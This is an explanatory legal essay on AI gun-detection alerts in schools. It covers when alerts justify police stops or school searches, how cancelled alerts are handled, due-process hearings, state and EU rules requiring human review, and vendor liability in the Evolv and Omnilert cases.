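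An AI alert is better than that caller's tip in one respect, because it includes a picture that an officer can judge. US courts have not settled whether an alert alone creates reasonable suspicion, and they refuse to put a number on the standard. In a 1982 survey by the law professor C.M.A. McCauliff, federal judges put it at a probability of about 30% on average. In Baltimore County, fewer than 1% of forwarded alerts required police. To raise the probability of a gun from 1% to 30%, an officer would need further evidence that is about 42 times as likely to appear when there is a gun as when there isn't. A clear picture of a pistol would be enough, but a blurred picture of something dark near a boy's hip probably wouldn't. The software's score adds little, since every forwarded alert has already passed the threshold.

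The civil rights lawyer Clarence Okoh therefore overstates the law in claiming that detectors generate reasonable suspicion and probable cause, though the claim may describe how officers treat alerts in practice.

Appeal courts have ruled on gunshot sensors before other AI security alerts. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), an officer in Peoria, Illinois, responded to gunshot alerts before dawn and stopped the only car he saw leaving the street. Terrill Rickmon, a passenger, had a gunshot wound, and police found a handgun in the car. A federal appeals court upheld the stop two to one. It relied on the alerts, the officer's quick arrival, the empty streets, the seriousness of the crime and his experience of gun violence in the area. The majority compared the sensors to an anonymous tipster and doubted that a single alert would be enough to justify a stop.

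The same year, in *United States v. Curry*, another federal appeals court ruled against officers in Richmond, Virginia, who had heard the shots themselves. They arrived within a minute and told several men walking nearby to lift their shirts. The court held that the officers had no reason to suspect any particular man. The court also covers Maryland, but Maryland's state courts don't have to follow its rulings.

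A camera alert singles out a person, though there may have been no crime, whereas a gunshot sensor points to a place where someone may have committed a crime, and police then have to work out who. A camera alert also gives police very little reason to suspect that person's friends. According to the Kenwood complaint, as Simpson describes it, officers searched the backpacks of Taki Allen's three friends, although the alert concerned only what Allen was holding. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law argues that police need separate grounds for each person they stop, which is consistent with *Curry*. However, some courts give officers more latitude to pat down the companions of someone they are arresting.

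The group also argues that an AI alert alone should never justify a stop, but courts may not go that far. A clear image of a teenager holding a pistol at a school, confirmed by a trained reviewer, is strong evidence of a crime. A similar image from a hospital car park would be weaker evidence in a state where adults may carry guns openly. In *United States v. Black* (2013), the court that later decided *Curry* held that openly carrying a gun can't by itself justify a stop where open carry is legal.

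### When may school staff search a student?

In *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985), a teacher caught a 14-year-old girl smoking in a school toilet. She denied it, so an assistant vice principal opened her purse, found cigarettes and rolling papers, kept looking, and found marijuana and signs that she was selling it. The Supreme Court upheld the search. It held that school staff don't need a warrant or probable cause, but a search must be justified at the start, and its scope must suit the reason for it and the student's age and sex.

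If a camera shows what looks like a gun going into a backpack, staff can almost certainly search the backpack. They can't read the student's phone, because it can't contain a gun. The case also shows that a minor suspicion can have serious consequences, since a search for cigarettes ended with the girl in juvenile court. A search prompted by an umbrella mistaken for a gun could end the same way.

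In *Safford Unified School District v. Redding* (2009), staff suspected a 13-year-old girl of carrying ibuprofen. The Court accepted the search of her backpack and outer clothing but not the search of her underwear, because staff had no sign that the pills were dangerous or that she had hidden them there.

Walk-through scanners have a different legal basis. State courts have generally let schools screen everyone for weapons without suspecting anyone in particular, as a California court did in *In re Latasha W.* (1998). The second check after a scanner alert is probably lawful as part of that routine, even where these checks find no weapons, as in Nashville's pilot. The routine covers looking in the bag for whatever set off the scanner, but not an interrogation.

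*T.L.O.* did not settle which rule applies when staff search alongside police. Lower courts usually hold school resource officers to the less strict school standard and outside officers to the ordinary police standard. Patrol officers answered the after-hours call at Kenwood, so the police standard would normally apply there.

### What remains of a cancelled alert?

Anyone who knows the alert was cancelled can no longer treat it as a reason to stop a student, unless they have seen something the reviewers didn't. The case is harder when an officer doesn't know about the cancellation.

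In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the Supreme Court let police stop a man because another department had circulated a flyer saying he was wanted for questioning about a robbery. Officers may rely on such a report without knowing the evidence behind it. But the stop is unlawful if the issuing department lacked reasonable suspicion, even if the officers acted in good faith.

At Kenwood, much depends on what the school resource officer and the police department knew when they passed on the report. A police employee had helped cancel the alert, and Omnilert says the cancellation went to every recipient. Courts disagree about how far one officer's knowledge counts as another's. The police could also argue that the screenshot looked like a gun to the officer who forwarded it. That argument is weak because three reviewers had watched the video, but a court might accept it if the officer could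 not have known about them.

Even an unlawful stop may have few consequences for police. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), an Alabama county's computer still listed an arrest warrant that the county had withdrawn five months before. A clerk noticed the error within about 15 minutes, but officers had already arrested Bennie Herring and found drugs and a gun. The Supreme Court let prosecutors use that evidence because the error came from isolated carelessness. It suggested it might rule differently on systematic or reckless errors. After a first failure, police therefore have a reason to fix how cancellations reach dispatchers.

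An innocent student's main remedy is a claim for damages, because there is no incriminating evidence for a court to exclude. In a federal civil rights suit, individual officers could often claim qualified immunity, because few rules about AI alerts are clearly established yet.

### Why a flag can't replace a hearing

In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court ruled that a public school must tell a student what they are accused of before suspending them for up to ten days. If the student denies it, the school must explain its evidence and listen to the student's side. The case involved Dwight Lopez, whose high school in Columbus, Ohio, suspended him in 1971 after a disturbance in its lunchroom. He said he had been a bystander, and nobody had ever told him what he was accused of doing.

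The hearing can take place within minutes of the incident, in a corridor, without a lawyer. If the student is dangerous, the school can remove them at once and hold the hearing as soon as practicable. An urgent alert can therefore justify sending a student home before the hearing. Longer suspensions and expulsions may require a more formal hearing, and federal law adds protections for students with disabilities. *Goss* doesn't bind private schools.

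A proper accusation names the rule, the words or object, and the time. A student can't answer an accusation that says only that the software flagged them. The evidence is the document or video itself, and the school should be able to show it even if the seller keeps the workings of its software secret. The student can then explain that a classmate typed the sentence, or that the object flagged as a rifle was a clarinet.

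The official has to be free to believe the student's explanation. If a school's policy suspended every student whose score passed 80%, no explanation could change the result. The same is true if an official treats the score as conclusive in a single case.

Criminal threat charges over flagged writing also require proof of the writer's state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker knew others might take the words as a threat and went ahead anyway. A student who types something violent and then deletes it may never have expected anyone to read it.

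### Do any states require someone to check an alert?

Washington came closest to requiring human control by law. Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 5956* (2026) would have banned schools from suspending or expelling students, or referring them to police, "based solely on" a score from an automated system. It would also have banned these actions when based on surveillance data "without independent human investigation and consideration of context". The state senate passed the bill 35 to 13 on 10 February, according to Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SSB 5956* (2026). BillTrack50's *WA SB5956* (2026) lists it as dead from 12 March.

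At Kenwood, the reviewers' independent investigation found no gun, so sending the old screenshot to police would probably have broken this rule. The bill would not have stopped a detector from starting a lockdown, because it covered only decisions about individual students.

The Washington bill was also flawed because it would have let schools give police a student's information from monitoring software only if another law required it, or if serious harm was imminent "on school grounds or at a school-sponsored event". An assistant principal who read a suicidal message at nine in the evening might have been unable to send police to the student's home. Federal privacy law lets schools share student records in a health or safety emergency wherever it occurs. A future bill could keep Washington's rule on investigation and use the federal exception for emergencies.

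Other states' laws mention human analysts but don't require anyone to confirm an alert. A Utah law, reproduced in FindLaw's *State board procurement for school security software* (2025), requires the state's gun detection contractor to run a monitoring centre with "highly trained analysts" who "rapidly communicate possible threats to end users". A contractor whose analysts forwarded every alert would arguably comply.

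Kansas asks for slightly more. Its tender, published by BidNet Direct, calls for analysts who "rapidly assess threats and communicate with law enforcement and school personnel". A person therefore reviews the software's alerts before the police are contacted, but that person works for the seller, and nobody at the school has to agree. A separate bill with a similar clause, the Kansas Legislature's *HB 2381* (2025), had not advanced beyond committee by January 2026.

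These clauses seem to come more from a company's sales efforts than from worries about false alarms. Carpenter (2025) reported that the $10 million Kansas programme began with a Pennsylvania company's 2024 request for an exclusive contract. Salina Post (2026) identifies the company as ZeroEyes, which already employs analysts of this kind and whose product the state now offers to schools. ALEC's *Use of AI Firearm Detection Software in Schools*, a model bill from a group that drafts legislation for conservative state lawmakers, uses much of the same wording. ZeroEyes' co-founder Sam Alaimo told Fortune (2024) that the company was "not paying legislators to write us into their bills". Whatever the motive, requiring an analyst to look first is better than having no such rule. An earlier proposal in the Wisconsin Legislature would have accepted software that could "follow authorized protocol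 autonomously" in place of an analyst.

Some recent measures address related questions. Arizona now lets a school board authorise its superintendent to modify a weapons detection system without asking the board first, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2370*. The Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2370* adds that the superintendent must report each change. If "modify" includes moving the detection threshold, one official can decide how much risk of missing a gun the district accepts, and the board learns of it afterwards. A 2026 bill in the Minnesota Legislature would give schools priority for video analytics grants if they plan for staff training and incident response.

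Maryland lawmakers ordered a study in 2025 of how best to detect weapons in schools and "rapidly report" them to police, according to the General Assembly's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools*. The Kenwood incident later that year showed that corrections need to be reported just as quickly. The state's Artificial Intelligence Ready Schools Act took effect on 1 June 2026, AfroTech reports. It requires the state to issue guidance, and school systems then have 120 days to adopt a matching policy. That guidance could include a rule on checking and cancelling weapon alerts.

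Federal Executive Order 14365 may discourage states from going further. It threatens to withhold broadband money from states that regulate AI in ways the administration opposes, according to Kansas City Defender's *Eight Police Cars Swarm a Black Teen, Guns Drawn, Over a Bag*. But the order's plan for a national law exempts state rules on child safety and on states' own use of AI, so a state rule about how public schools handle alerts looks fairly safe.

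### What Europe's rules on automated decisions cover

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions based on a contract, on explicit consent or on a law that authorises them with safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still give their own view, contest the result and demand that a human step in.

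The SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, from the EU's highest court, made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by having someone click "approve". SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman whose loan application was then refused. It argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company would have been accountable for the score, because the lender didn't know how it worked and the agency hadn't refused the loan.

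By the same reasoning, a detector's seller could be making the decision if a school nearly always follows the detector's score. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, a token check is likewise not enough, and the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the result. An analyst who watches the video and regularly cancels alerts would qualify, but one who approves images in under a second might not.

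The SCHUFA case concerned contracts, though, and no court has confirmed that its reasoning applies to schools. A gun detector also scores an object rather than a person, so Article 22 would matter only once somebody used that score against an identifiable student, for example by calling the police about him. Article 22 probably doesn't cover a lockdown of the whole building. A separate EU directive places a similar restriction on automated decisions by police.

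The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Sellers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, overrule them and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

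Camera gun detection isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The education entries cover admissions, grading and cheating in exams, so software that watches students for guns probably isn't high-risk. Two other entries might apply to some products. One covers AI used to dispatch police and other emergency services, which could include a detector that calls them automatically. The other covers identifying people remotely by their faces or bodies. If a seller added face recognition to identify the person with the gun, two people would normally have to confirm the match separately before anyone acted on it. This is the Act's clearest requirement for human review, but it doesn't apply to ordinary gun alerts.

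### What can sellers promise, and when are they liable?

The FTC sued Evolv over its marketing in November 2024. The settlement bars Evolv from making unsupported claims about how well its scanners find weapons or ignore harmless items, how they compare with metal detectors, and how much staff time they save. Evolv paid no fine, but it had to let certain school customers cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Blad reports that Evolv offered 65 districts the chance to cancel and five did. The other 60 may have been satisfied with the scanners or may have had no replacement for them.

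The order binds only Evolv and covers only what the company tells people. A company can still sell a detector that is wrong half the time if it describes the detector honestly, and the settlement does not govern what a school does after an alert.

The two lawsuits against Omnilert test whether a seller also owes something to the students. The students in the Kenwood case claim negligence, so they have to show that Omnilert was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, says in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026) that what school officials and police did afterwards doesn't "necessarily erase" the company's negligence. Courts generally excuse the first careless party only if what happened next was hard to foresee, and the product's purpose is to bring police after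 a gun alert.

The cancellation makes the students' case against Omnilert harder. District staff had corrected Omnilert's mistake before anyone was hurt, and the harm followed because a principal acted on the original alert. Omnilert can argue that it couldn't have foreseen this. The students may do better to argue that the display was badly designed than that the software misidentified a bag of crisps. Maryland's inspector general found that zooming in on the image could hide the cancellation message, and a company that designs an emergency display can foresee that people will zoom in.

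The Antioch case, over a gun the software missed, rests on other legal theories. Antonyous Henin alleges defective design, failure to warn, negligent misrepresentation and breaches of Tennessee's consumer protection law, which allows triple damages. Security Business considers the failure-to-warn claim potentially the most important, because Omnilert could lose on it even if the software worked as designed. That claim depends on whether the company told the district clearly enough about the software's limits. The misrepresentation claim may be harder for a student to win, since he will probably have to show that somebody relied on the advertising, and it was the district that bought the software. Henin's claim against the installer raises the newer question of how much care a company owes when it sets up someone else's AI.

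Sellers also advertise a federal anti-terrorism designation under the SAFETY Act, which several state programmes require. Evolv and Omnilert received it in 2025, according to the Kansas City Defender. The designation limits a seller's liability only for claims arising from an attack that the Secretary of Homeland Security has determined to be an act of terrorism. It would not cover claims over a false alarm, or over a school shooting without that determination.

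### NIST's voluntary framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It recommends that organisations define who does what when people and AI work together, document how people oversee the system, and test it in conditions similar to those they will use it in. They should also have a way to override the system or switch it off, and a plan for handling incidents. For a school, this would mean a written list of reviewers, a staged test on its own cameras and a record of every cancellation that failed.

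The framework is voluntary and sets no limit on false alarms or review time. Writing in Baltimore Beat after the Kenwood incident, Okoh and Marika Pfefferkorn urged schools to train administrators and purchasing staff in it. A district could make it binding on a seller by including it in the contract. In a negligence case, a court may treat a recognised standard as evidence of what reasonable care requires, so a district or seller that ignored the framework might have to explain why.
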